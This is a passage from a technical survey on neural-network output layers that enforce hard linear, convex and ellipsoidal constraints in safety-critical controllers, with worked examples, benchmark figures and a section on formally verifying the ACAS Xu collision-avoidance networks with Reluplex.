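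The proof shows that the layer can enlarge the network's error by at most a constant factor. Let *t* be the target's value at some input and e = ‖f − t‖ the error of the raw output. Since *t* obeys the constraints, *f* can overshoot a limit only by as much as *Af* differs from *At*. The violations therefore have a combined size of at most ‖A‖e, where the norm ‖A‖ is the most by which *A* can stretch a vector. The layer multiplies the violations by A⁺, once for the lower limits and once for the upper ones, so the error after the layer is at most

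(1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) e.

This factor has a largest value *K* over the whole set of inputs. Meeting a given tolerance takes a plain network whose error is *K* times smaller, and such a network exists by the ordinary approximation theorem.

For the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, the factor is about 6. For the almost parallel pair it is about 41, so the guarantee gets weaker as the rows get closer to parallel. By comparison, moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the error.

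The theorem establishes that a good network exists, but not how large it must be or whether training will find it. This is why the network with the layer could fit slightly worse than the plain one when the curve-fitting data covered the whole range. It also covers only targets that obey the constraints. If a designer chooses an overly cautious barrier, the best controller may violate it, and no network with the layer can then closely approximate that controller.

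None of this shows that the constraints make the system safe. Zhao and colleagues note that their own layer's guarantee applies only to the specified constraints and does not cover a hazard that the designer left out.

### When training receives no signal

Training uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss. The layer can reduce this gradient to zero. With the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, the raw outputs (2, 1) and (3, 4) both violate both constraints, and the layer sends them to the same corner, (1, 0), where both constraints hold with equality. Small changes to either raw output don't change the result, so an example that produces one of them contributes nothing to training. The same thing happens whenever there are as many constraints as outputs and the raw output violates all of them.

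The gradient can also vanish when only some constraints are violated, if the remaining error points straight across their boundaries. Min and Azizan demonstrated this with a small network with two outputs and the constraint y₂ ≤ 0.9. They trained it on a single example with the target (−0.5, 0.5), well inside the permitted set. With a low learning rate, the constrained output moved along the boundary until only its second component was wrong, and then training stopped. That component needed to decrease, but small changes in its raw value had no effect while that value was above 0.9.

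Adding a second example solved the problem. The network uses the same weights for both examples, so the non-zero gradient from one also changed the raw output for the other. With the single example, a learning rate ten times higher worked too. Min and Azizan argue that vanishing gradients are rare in practice because training normally uses batches of many examples. They also suggest a warm start, in which the network trains for the first few rounds without the layer, with penalties for violations, so that most of its raw outputs are already permitted when the layer is added. They used the warm start only for the optimisation problems with 100 outputs, where *A* had 100 rows.

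How often the problem occurs depends on the number of outputs. If a controller has one command and one constraint row, every violation makes the gradient zero. The sinking aircraft at 50 m would give no training signal for any raw command below 2.5 m/s², even if 4 m/s² were the best choice. Training would have to rely on other states to move the weights. That can work, since the curve-fitting network also had a single output and learned well without a warm start, though with a simple error measure and only one input.

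### Any number of linear constraints

CAffNet, the layer by Zhao and colleagues, removes the restriction on the number and rank of the rows. It relies on the fact that at any point on the boundary of a polyhedron, at least one of the constraints holds with equality. For every subset with no more constraints than there are outputs, the layer treats those constraints as equalities and moves the raw output to the nearest point where they all hold. It discards any of these points that violate another constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output.

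Suppose we add the constraint y₂ ≥ −2.5 to y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. There are now three constraints on two outputs, which is more than HardNet-Aff can handle. For the raw output (2, −3), CAffNet has six candidates.

| Constraints treated as equalities | Candidate | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ = 1 | (1, −3) | breaks y₂ ≥ −2.5 |
| y₁ + y₂ = 1 | (3, −2) | breaks y₁ ≤ 1 |
| y₂ = −2.5 | (2, −2.5) | breaks y₁ ≤ 1 |
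| y₁ = 1 and y₁ + y₂ = 1 | (1, 0) | permitted, 3.16 away |
| y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −2.5 | (1, −2.5) | permitted, 1.12 away |
| y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₂ = −2.5 | (3.5, −2.5) | breaks y₁ ≤ 1 |

The layer returns (1, −2.5), the nearest permitted output. If any permitted output exists, at least one candidate passes the check. This is because every non-empty polyhedron has a smallest face, such as a corner, on which all the constraints hold. The equalities that define this face form one of the subsets. The candidate for that subset lies on the face, so it passes the check.

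The full version of CAffNet adds a second trainable network, whose output *w* moves each candidate along its face, so the result may be a permitted output that serves the task better than the nearest one. Zhao and colleagues prove that CAffNet, too, is a universal approximator.

However, *w* can make the command jump. With the single constraint y₁ ≤ 1 and w = (0, 2), the layer leaves (1, 0) unchanged but sends (1.001, 0) to (1, 2). The main theorem on barrier functions assumes a controller without jumps, so it does not cover this layer. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with Filippov's notion of a solution, which allows the system at a jump to follow any average of the commands on either side. Each of those commands obeys the linear barrier condition, so their averages do too, and the system stays in the safe set. This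 does not show that a real actuator can tolerate such jumps.

The drawback of this generality is the number of subsets CAffNet must consider. Zhao and colleagues tested problems with five outputs and eleven constraints, counting each equality as two inequalities, which makes 1,023 candidates per input. CAffNet needed about 1,300 milliseconds for 1,000 test problems, compared with 1.8 for HardNet-Aff and 25,700 for a conventional optimiser. It broke no constraints, while HardNet-Aff missed nearly all of the equalities by small amounts. The theorem on HardNet-Aff does not cover this case, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately used more rows than outputs. In their curve-fitting test, which had one output, two upper limits and two lower limits, a designer could have met HardNet-Aff's conditions by combining the tighter upper limit and the tighter lower limit into a single row.

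CAffNet-Lite, which *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* presents in detail, keeps only the single constraints and the subsets of the largest size. In the test with eleven constraints, this leaves 473 candidates and cuts the time by about 45%, with the same solution quality. With two outputs it saves nothing, because every subset has one or two members anyway. For a fixed number of outputs, the number of candidates in both the full and Lite versions grows with the same power of the number of constraints, so the saving is closer to a constant factor than to the change from exponential to polynomial growth that Zhao and colleagues describe. In a test on an aircraft model with three commands, CAffNet-Lite ran faster than the full version but learned more slowly.

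The proof for CAffNet-Lite works if the permitted set has corners, as it does when every command has a minimum and a maximum. Without corners, CAffNet-Lite can fail to find a permitted output. One example has three outputs with the constraints y₁ ≤ 0, y₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 5, the raw output (1, 1, 0), and w = 0. The full CAffNet finds (0, 0, 0) from the pair y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0. CAffNet-Lite skips the pairs, and none of its four candidates is permitted.

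Zhao and colleagues also let training adjust the barrier constant α by multiplying it by another network's output. The safe set remains invariant for any multiplier that leaves at least one permitted command, but whether the multiplier does so now depends on trained weights. For the sinking aircraft, any multiplier of zero or more still permits a full pull-up, while a negative one would require more than the actuators can deliver. A designer would have to rule out negative values separately.

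### Mixing a task network with a safe network

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, avoid listing subsets by using two networks. They train a task network to perform well, and construct a safe network whose output obeys all the constraints for every input in a known region. The final output is the average

y = (1 − β) · task output + β · safe output,

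with the smallest weight β that satisfies the constraints. If the task output breaks a limit by *v*, and the safe output is inside the same limit by a margin *s*, the required weight is v/(v + s). The layer computes this for every broken limit and uses the largest value. For the raw output (2, −3) with the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, a safe output of (0, 0) gives v = 1 and s = 1, so β = ½ and the result is (1, −1.5). This is farther from the raw output than HardNet-Aff's (1, −2). If there are equalities, a closed formula first moves the task output to the nearest point that satisfies them.

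The difficult part is finding the safe network, which is done once, before training. Constante Flores and colleagues borrow decision rules from optimisation under uncertainty, where a rule fixed in advance gives a valid decision for every possible outcome. Their safe network is a linear function of the input, with coefficients chosen to maximise the smallest margin over the whole region. Choosing these coefficients involves infinitely many inputs, but duality, a standard tool of optimisation, turns it into a finite problem. If only the right-hand sides of the constraints change with the input, this problem is a linear program. If the coefficients of the outputs change too, it is a semidefinite program, which is harder but still practical to solve.

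Constante Flores and colleagues prove a universal approximation theorem for the combination, but they assume a much richer family of safe networks than a single linear rule. If the margin is positive, a single linear rule is enough. As the task network's error shrinks, so do its violations, and β shrinks with them because *s* never falls below the margin. The final output then depends less on the safe network and approaches the target.

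The method handles far larger problems than CAffNet can. The largest test, with 1,527 outputs and 1,496 constraints, was to choose the lowest-cost generator outputs for a power grid. The combined network broke no constraints, and its costs were on average 1% above the optimum, compared with 11.5% for the safe network alone. It took 2.5 milliseconds per problem, while a commercial solver took 5.5. But the solver was faster on four of the six test problems, and the two ran on different hardware.

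The starting point of training also made a large difference in one of these tests. On a mid-sized grid, a task network trained from scratch finished 10.6% above the optimal cost, about as bad as the safe network alone. When training began by imitating the safe network, the final gap was zero. Imitating first made little difference on the other problems.

For control, the main obstacle is the assumption that the constraints depend linearly on the input. The sinking aircraft's limit contains the square of its speed, so it does not fit without reformulation. Even when the constraints fit, there may be no linear rule that is safe across the whole region, although every input has a permitted output. The guarantee also holds only within the region the designer specified.

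### Constraints that conflict

None of these layers has a valid answer when no output satisfies all the constraints. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) lets the designer rank the constraints and gives up the less important ones. The ranking may be partial. In the paper's driving example, avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the lane, but neither lane boundary ranks above the other. PoSafeNet applies the single-constraint formula to each constraint in turn, starting with the lowest priority, so that later corrections can override earlier ones.

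For the sinking aircraft at 50 m, passenger comfort allows at most 2 m/s² and the barrier requires at least 2.5 m/s². If the barrier ranks higher, the layer first lowers any command above 2 to 2, then raises the result to 2.5. This exceeds the comfort limit but keeps the aircraft above the floor. Ranking does not help when the barrier conflicts with the actuator's limit, as it does at 30 m.

Applying the constraints in sequence can also violate one unnecessarily. Suppose y₁ ≤ 1 has low priority, y₂ ≤ y₁ has high priority, and the raw output is (1, 3). The output already satisfies the low-priority constraint, so the first step changes nothing. The second step moves it to (2, 2), which violates that constraint, even though (1, 1) satisfies both. This example contradicts Wong and colleagues' claim that PoSafeNet violates lower-priority constraints only when necessary. The claim does hold for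 two constraints whose vectors *a* have a non-negative dot product, because correcting one then never worsens the other.

When the ranking does not fix the order of the constraints, PoSafeNet uses several output heads, each with its own raw output and permitted order. Three unranked obstacles can be ordered in six ways, so the network has six heads. It can select one head, which always respects the ranking, or average them all, which may not. If one head ends with the comfort limit and outputs 2 m/s², and another ends with the barrier and outputs 2.5 m/s², their average of 2.25 m/s² breaks both rules. Wong and colleagues prove that averaging is safe when the unranked constraints do not oppose each other. They designed their navigation and robot-arm tests to meet this condition, but say that the driving test may not meet it, so the safety results for that test are only empirical.

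The method takes little computing time because each head needs only one short formula per constraint. A simulated run past three obstacles took 0.28 seconds with a single selected head and 1.5 seconds with averaging. A plain network took 0.03 seconds, and layers that solve a small optimisation problem at every step took between 5.5 and 36 seconds.

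## Output layers that compute the projection step by step

The closed-form formulas work when there are only a few constraints, all with flat boundaries. There is usually no practical formula for the nearest permitted output if a boundary is curved, there are many constraints, or the permitted commands form separate regions. The output layer then has to search for that output at every control step, before the command is due.

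### Why most constraints have no closed formula

Curved limits appear when a controller works in discrete time. The barrier condition is linear in the command because it limits how fast *h* changes at one instant. But a digital controller holds each command for a time step, so a more careful condition limits the value of *h* at the end of the step. If the sinking aircraft at 50 m holds the command *u* for one second, its margin afterwards is −10 + 4.5u − 0.1u² metres. With one command, the limit is still easy to calculate, because the quadratic formula gives the weakest command that keeps the margin non-negative, about 2.3 m/s².

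With two commands, a quadratic limit often encloses an ellipse. The nearest point on a circle lies on the line to its centre, but finding the nearest point on an ellipse means solving an equation of degree four for where the connecting line meets the boundary at a right angle. With three commands, the equation has degree six, and equations of that degree have no general formula. Flat constraints become difficult when there are many of them, because the number of combinations of boundaries to check grows quickly, as it did for CAffNet.

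The alternative is to start from a guess and correct it repeatedly. Some algorithms keep the output inside the permitted set at every step, so the controller can stop them at any time and use the result. Others reach the set only in the limit, so a controller that stops one early may issue a command that violates the constraint, perhaps only slightly.

### A convex program inside the network

HardNet-Cvx, by Min and Azizan, is the most direct approach. For every input *x*, the layer solves the problem

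minimise ‖z − f(x)‖ over all z in C(x),

where f(x) is the raw output and C(x) is the permitted set, which must be convex. They present this as a conceptual framework and leave the choice of solver open. Existing software can solve such problems and also compute how the solution changes with the raw output, which training requires.

Min and Azizan prove a universal approximation theorem here too. Because the set is convex, a plain network's accuracy carries over without the factor *K* that HardNet-Aff needs. However, the theorem concerns a kind of average error over the inputs, so the largest error could still be big. It also assumes the layer finds the exact nearest point, but a solver stops at an approximation.

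### Operator splitting

*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaced the general-purpose solver with one designed for projections. Its layer, Πnet, splits a difficult set into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, it introduces an extra variable w = y₁ + y₂ and requires w ≤ 1. One set is defined only by equalities, and a matrix formula gives the nearest point in it. The other is defined only by limits on single variables, which the layer enforces by clipping. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm alternates between the two projections and carries a running correction from step to step, so that the result approaches the nearest permitted output.

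Suppose a single output has the limit y ≤ 1 and its raw value is 2. If the layer treats the limit as a general inequality and starts from zero, with the algorithm's settings at σ = ½ and ω = 1, its successive outputs are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.125, 1.125, 1.094, 1.063 and 1.039. Every output from the fourth onwards exceeds the limit, the tenth by 0.014 and the twentieth by 0.00003.

The layer takes its output directly after projecting onto the equality constraints, so these hold after every step, while the inequalities hold only in the limit as the number of steps grows. With linear constraints, each further digit of accuracy takes roughly the same number of extra steps, but with general convex constraints, ten times the accuracy can take ten times as many steps. Grontas and colleagues call Πnet feasible by design because of this convergence, which does not guarantee that every output satisfies the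 constraints.

Training could differentiate through each step in turn, but the computer would then have to store them all. Πnet uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the end point. Let *s* be the algorithm's internal state and Φ one step of it. At the end another step changes nothing, so s = Φ(s, f). If the raw output changes by a small amount *df*, the end point must change by a *ds* that keeps this equation true:

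ds = (∂Φ/∂s) ds + (∂Φ/∂f) df.

This is a linear system for *ds*. In the example above, its solution correctly leaves the output at 1 when the raw output moves from 2 to 2.01. Πnet solves the system approximately and uses the last computed state instead of the true end point. Both approximations make the training gradient less accurate, but they don't affect whether an output is permitted.

Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with a general convex solver layer on problems with 100 outputs, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. On an ordinary processor, Πnet solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.1 seconds, while the general layer took 2.6 seconds. A controller solves one problem at a time, and the gap was much smaller for a single problem, which took Πnet 5 milliseconds and the general layer 12. On small convex problems, a conventional solver that reuses its calculations between problems took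 0.6 milliseconds, about a ninth of the time Πnet took on a graphics processor. With 1,000 outputs, Πnet was about ten times faster than that solver. So for a vehicle with a few commands, Πnet's main advantage is probably in training.

An automatic procedure sets the number of steps in advance by testing 150 problems with random raw outputs. For the larger problems, it set 50 steps with a rescaled constraint matrix and 350 without rescaling. Fixing the number makes the computing time predictable, but the output may violate the constraints by a larger amount if the input is unlike those tested.

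### Nonlinear constraints

DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, was an early layer for nonlinear constraints. The network predicts some of the outputs, and the layer computes the others from the equality constraints. The layer then takes gradient steps that reduce violations of the inequality constraints while the equalities still hold. For example, if the limit is y ≤ 1 and the raw output is 2, each gradient step of size 0.1 on (y − 1)² removes a fifth of the remaining excess, so about 0.11 is left after ten steps.

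Computing some outputs from the others can fail. Min and Azizan give the example x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1. At x = 0 the equation does not contain y₁, and at x = 1 it does not contain y₂, so neither output can always be computed from the other. They also found that DC3 is sensitive to the number and size of its gradient steps. In their curve-fitting experiment, DC3 reduced the largest violation only from 3.16 to 2.31. Grontas and colleagues report that DC3 diverged on their problems with 1,000 outputs until they reduced the step size to 10⁻⁸.

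Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extended the HardNet-Aff formula to nonlinear constraints. (Min and Azizan are among the co-authors.) At the current output, the layer replaces each curved constraint with its tangent, applies a modified version of the formula, and repeats. Each step is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r,

where the rows of *J* are the gradients of the constraints and *r* lists the violations. With ε = 0 this is the HardNet-Aff correction. That correction preserves the value of every satisfied constraint, so with curved constraints the output can slide along a boundary without ever reaching the permitted set. A positive ε relaxes this restriction. It also makes the inverse exist when there are more constraints than outputs, and it shortens the steps, which keeps the output closer to where the tangents are accurate.

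For the constraint y² ≤ 1, a raw output of 2 and ε = 0.3, the first three steps give 1.264, 1.038 and 1.003. Each is much closer to the limit than the one before, but all three are still outside it.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total squared violation shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, under several assumptions. Two of these are that ε is greater than L/2, where L bounds how quickly the gradient of half the squared violation can change, and that this gradient is nonzero while any violation remains. An elliptical obstacle breaks the second assumption because the constraint's gradient is zero at the obstacle's exact centre. The correction there is also zero, so a planned position at the centre does not move.

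They tested the layer on predictive control of a unicycle robot with one elliptical obstacle. For each starting state, the network produced a ten-step plan with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The layer ran for 500 steps with ε = 0.3. Each of the plan's motion equations links a position to the one before it, which makes *L* at least 2, so the theorem requires ε to be greater than 1. The theorem therefore does not cover this test, and the evidence for convergence is empirical. The table gives the results over 100 starting states.

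| Measure | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in the motion equations | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of a command limit | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |

HardNet++ had by far the lowest cost, and its worst obstacle violation put a planned position only about 0.3% of the way from the ellipse's edge to its centre. The error in the motion equations matters more, because the robot would not arrive exactly where the plan says, so a plan that barely clears the obstacle might still lead to a collision.

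### Approaching the boundary from inside

An algorithm can avoid these leftover violations if it starts inside the permitted set and never leaves. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) do this for a single ellipsoid and apply the method to a simulated drone in a maze. A planner covers the route with overlapping ellipsoidal cells of position and velocity, and a discrete-time barrier condition gives an ellipse of accelerations that keep the drone in its current cell.

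Let *v* be the centre of the ellipsoid and *p* the raw output. The function g(u) = (u − v)ᵀM(u − v) is 0 at the centre and 1 on the boundary. The layer starts at *v* and passes the output through a fixed number of blocks, each of which computes

u ← u − γ[(u − p) + 2m g(u)ᵏ⁻¹ M(u − v)].

The first term in the brackets pulls the output towards *p*, and the second pushes it back towards the centre. The exponent *k* grows by one with each block, so the second term becomes negligible except near the boundary.

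To keep the output inside, the weight *m* must be large enough and the step size γ small enough:

m ≥ max(0, √g(p) − 1) / (2λ₋) and 0 < γ ≤ 1 / (1 + (4k − 2)mλ₊).

Here λ₋ and λ₊ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of *M*, which correspond to the longest and shortest axes. The proof is easiest to follow for a circle of radius 1. If the current output is at distance *r* from the centre and the raw output at distance *R*, the next output is at most

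(1 − γ)r − 2γm r²ᵏ⁻¹ + γR

from the centre. At r = 1 this equals 1 + γ(R − 1 − 2m), which the condition on *m* keeps at or below 1. The condition on γ ensures that the expression grows with *r*, so it is no larger anywhere inside the circle. An output that starts at the centre therefore stays inside, whatever the network's weights and however many blocks there are.

The layer also computes a bound on its distance from the exact nearest point without knowing that point. It starts with E = 1/λ₋, the square of the longest half-axis, because no point of the ellipsoid is farther from the centre. Each block then updates

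E ← qE + (1 − q)m/k, with q = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

and the distance is at most √E. The factor *q* reflects the progress of one step. The term with m/k allows for the push towards the centre, and it shrinks as *k* grows. The outputs themselves do not appear in this calculation, so an engineer can work out how many blocks a given accuracy requires before running any of them.

The table shows the layer applied to an ellipse with half-axes 1 and ½, centred on the origin. The nearest permitted point is (1, 0) for both raw outputs.

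| Blocks | Distance from (1, 0) for raw output (1.02, 0) | Bound | Distance from (1, 0) for raw output (2, 0) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.219 | 0.600 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.066 | 0.413 | 0.835 |
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.220 | 0.736 |

Every output in the table is permitted, but the layer converges slowly when the raw output is far outside an elongated ellipse, because *m* must then be large, which forces γ to be small. The trained drone policy rarely had this problem, since its forbidden commands were typically about 2% beyond the boundary. Across roughly 740 forbidden commands, the output after ten blocks was on average about 0.1 m/s² from the permitted acceleration nearest the command, and the bound on this distance averaged 0.4 m/s².

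The conditions depend on the current raw output, so the layer must recompute *m* and γ for each command. Findeisen and colleagues also tried fixed values that would be safe for any network output, but the steps became so conservative that no flight reached its goal in time. The researchers have not yet extended the method to sets formed by several ellipsoids.

### Unions of polyhedra

Suppose a drone must avoid a tower by turning left or right at 10 degrees per second or more. Its permitted commands then form two separate sets. ShardNet, by Chung and Kousik, first chooses one set and then applies HardNet-Cvx to it. It chooses using a second network, a classifier that takes the state and the raw command and predicts the distance to each set. ShardNet predicts the distances because computing them exactly would mean solving an optimisation problem for each set, and there may be thousands of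 sets.

The command is still safe if the classifier chooses the wrong piece. Suppose the raw command is 2 degrees per second to the right and the nearest permitted command is 10 to the right. If a poor classifier chose the left piece, the projection would return 10 to the left instead. The drone would take a worse route but still avoid the tower, provided the pieces come from a control invariant set. The classifier might also alternate between left and right and delay the drone. Chung and Kousik leave the effect of such jumps to future work.

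ShardNet must not choose an empty piece, because the projection has no valid answer on one. If a wall blocks the left side, for example, the left piece contains no commands, and the classifier's prediction for it is meaningless because training skips empty pieces. ShardNet therefore uses an exact test to identify empty pieces. It gives an empty piece a score of 1, a piece that already contains the raw command a score of 0, and every other piece a score strictly between them, then chooses the piece with the lowest score. The proof requires only that at least one piece is non-empty for every input. Testing a piece normally means solving a linear program, but the designer can compute in advance the states in which each piece is non-empty, which leaves a few inequalities to check in operation. If all the scores are 1, no permitted command exists and a backup controller has to take over.

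### Tolerances, rounding and "zero violation"

ShardNet's projection is exact only in theory, because its solver, like most, stops when the remaining error falls below a tolerance. Grontas and colleagues count a problem as solved if no constraint is violated by more than 0.001 and the objective value is within 5% of the optimum. They regard 0.00001 as high accuracy.

Whether an error of 0.001 is acceptable depends on its units and its effect on the system. Suppose each command to the sinking aircraft may be 0.001 m/s² weaker than the barrier requires. At a sink speed of 20 m/s, the margin *h* can then decrease up to 20 × 0.001/5 = 0.004 m/s faster than permitted. With α = 1 per second, *h* can fall at most 4 mm below zero, so raising the floor by a centimetre would more than cover the error.

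Rounding affects closed-form formulas too. HardNet-Aff moves a forbidden output exactly onto the limit, and rounding can then push it slightly past. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so a height of around 10,000 metres is accurate only to about a millimetre.

Rounding can also break the reasoning in a proof. ShardNet computes the scores between 0 and 1 with a logistic function. With Chung and Kousik's settings and 32-bit arithmetic, the score for any predicted distance above about 8.7 rounds to exactly 1, the same as for an empty piece. If this happened to every usable piece, ShardNet could choose an empty one or wrongly report that no permitted command exists. Giving empty pieces a score of 2 would prevent both errors.

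Designers usually handle small errors by tightening the limit, for example by enforcing 2.501 m/s² when the barrier requires 2.5. This gives a guarantee only if the designer can prove a bound on the error. The ellipsoid layer needs an allowance only for rounding, but for Πnet or HardNet++ with a fixed number of steps, the published tests give measured errors, which do not prove a bound. Equalities cannot be tightened, because they leave no room on either side. If the set is convex and the designer knows a safe output well inside it, a last step can take a weighted average of the safe output and the layer's output, as Constante Flores and colleagues do. With a violation of 0.001 and a margin of 1, the safe output needs a weight of only about 0.001.

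A reported violation of zero may therefore mean several things. In Min and Azizan's optimisation test, HardNet-Aff and DC3 both have 0.0 in every violation column, but HardNet-Aff's zeros follow from a theorem, while DC3's are measurements rounded to one decimal. Computer arithmetic almost never satisfies 50 equalities exactly, so even a count of zero violated equalities implies that errors below some tolerance were not counted. Averaging can also hide a violation on a single problem. Grontas and colleagues report an average violation of 0.00000 for Πnet over 1,024 test problems, and the figure would be the same if one problem violated a constraint by 0.005 and the rest were exact. They also plot the problems individually, and the violations are low throughout.

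### Computing deadlines

A controller that issues 50 commands a second has at most 20 milliseconds for each. A solver that runs until it reaches a tolerance may take much longer on some inputs than on others. In Grontas and colleagues' tests on convex problems with 1,000 outputs, the conventional solver typically took 60 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 950. Πnet, which runs a fixed number of steps, took a median of 6 milliseconds and at most 15. On large problems with conic constraints, its median was 12 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 44 and would miss the 20-millisecond deadline. These maximums are the slowest runs observed on a desktop computer, and a proved worst case would also have to account for the processor and its other tasks.

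If time runs out, the ellipsoid layer can return its latest output, which is always permitted. Most other iterative layers would need a backup command ready. The ellipsoid layer also needs little memory. Findeisen and colleagues compiled an earlier version of their drone policy, including the layer, for a microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M4F processor, where it used about 36 KiB of flash and less than 5 KiB of working memory. On a laptop processor, the policy and ten blocks took 22 microseconds per command, and the control interval is 100 milliseconds. They have not yet measured whether it meets the deadline on the drone's own hardware.

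## Formal verification of aircraft collision-avoidance networks

An engineer can try to prove that a trained network already obeys a rule, rather than add an output layer to enforce it. The networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table are a popular test case for such proofs. Verifiers have proved many properties of these networks, but researchers have also found encounters in which the networks steer an aircraft into a near collision.

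### The research networks and the standardised system

ACAS Xu chooses an advisory for one aircraft, the ownship, when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. It has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading relative to the ownship, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. ACAS Xu scores each advisory and issues the one with the lowest score.

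Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that the 2-gigabyte table of scores is already a coarser version of data that take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The proposed replacement, a set of 45 networks, takes up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, which leaves five inputs. It has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total and outputs five scores.

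These networks approximate an early version of the table. They are not the ACAS Xu that the standards organisation RTCA published as DO-386, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* calls them an alternative design. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring a version with the 45 networks. However, neither flaws found in the networks nor proofs about them apply to the standardised system.

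### How a verifier handles a ReLU network

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get *z*, then outputs max(0, *z*). It is active if *z* is positive and inactive otherwise. If we knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a linear program could quickly find its largest output in a region. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive states.

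A network with two neurons is enough to show how verifiers reduce this number. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is to calculate bounds layer by layer. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that the two neurons cannot both output 1 for the same *x*.

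A case split on the first neuron's state proves the property. If the first neuron is active, *x* is positive, so the second neuron is inactive and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, *x* is zero or negative and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Two neurons have four combinations of states, but the verifier checks only two cases because fixing one neuron's state also fixes the other's. If the property were y ≤ 0.8, the same search would return a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

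A mixed-integer program expresses the two cases with a variable *b*, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If *z* always lies between −M and M, the neuron's output *a* must satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z + M(1 − b), a ≤ Mb.

With b = 1 these conditions reduce to a = z, and with b = 0 they reduce to a = 0. A solver usually starts by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. In the example, M is 1, so the two neurons can output at most (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without any split. With a looser M of 10, the same calculation would only prove that y is at most 10. Much of a verifier's work is therefore tightening the bounds.

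*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of splits by postponing them. Its solver lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and then repairs the mismatch. In the worked example, which uses the equations of the two-neuron network, the solver looks for an *x* between 0 and 1 that gives a *y* between 0.5 and 1. With every value at zero, *y* is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5. For the sum to be right, the first neuron's output must also be 0.5, and so must its input and *x*. The second neuron's input is then −0.5 and its output stays at zero. All the values are now consistent, so the solver has found an answer without splitting.

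Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, it often needed to split on only about 10% of the neurons. When tested on eight simple properties, each of which had a solution, Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. A leading mixed-integer solver solved three within the four-hour limit, and none of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so worst-case running time probably remains exponential for any verifier.

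### What Reluplex proved about the ten properties

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties the networks were supposed to have. Each applies to a limited region of inputs, and some apply to only one of the 45 networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
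| 2. "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory in the same situation | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
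| 6. "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | not given |
| 8. "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| 9. "Strong left" if an intruder is nearby, even after "weak right" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away | 1 | proved | 6 hours |

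A network can violate a property without being dangerous. The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it. The proofs also have a small gap, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitors the rounding errors but does not rule out that one affects a result.

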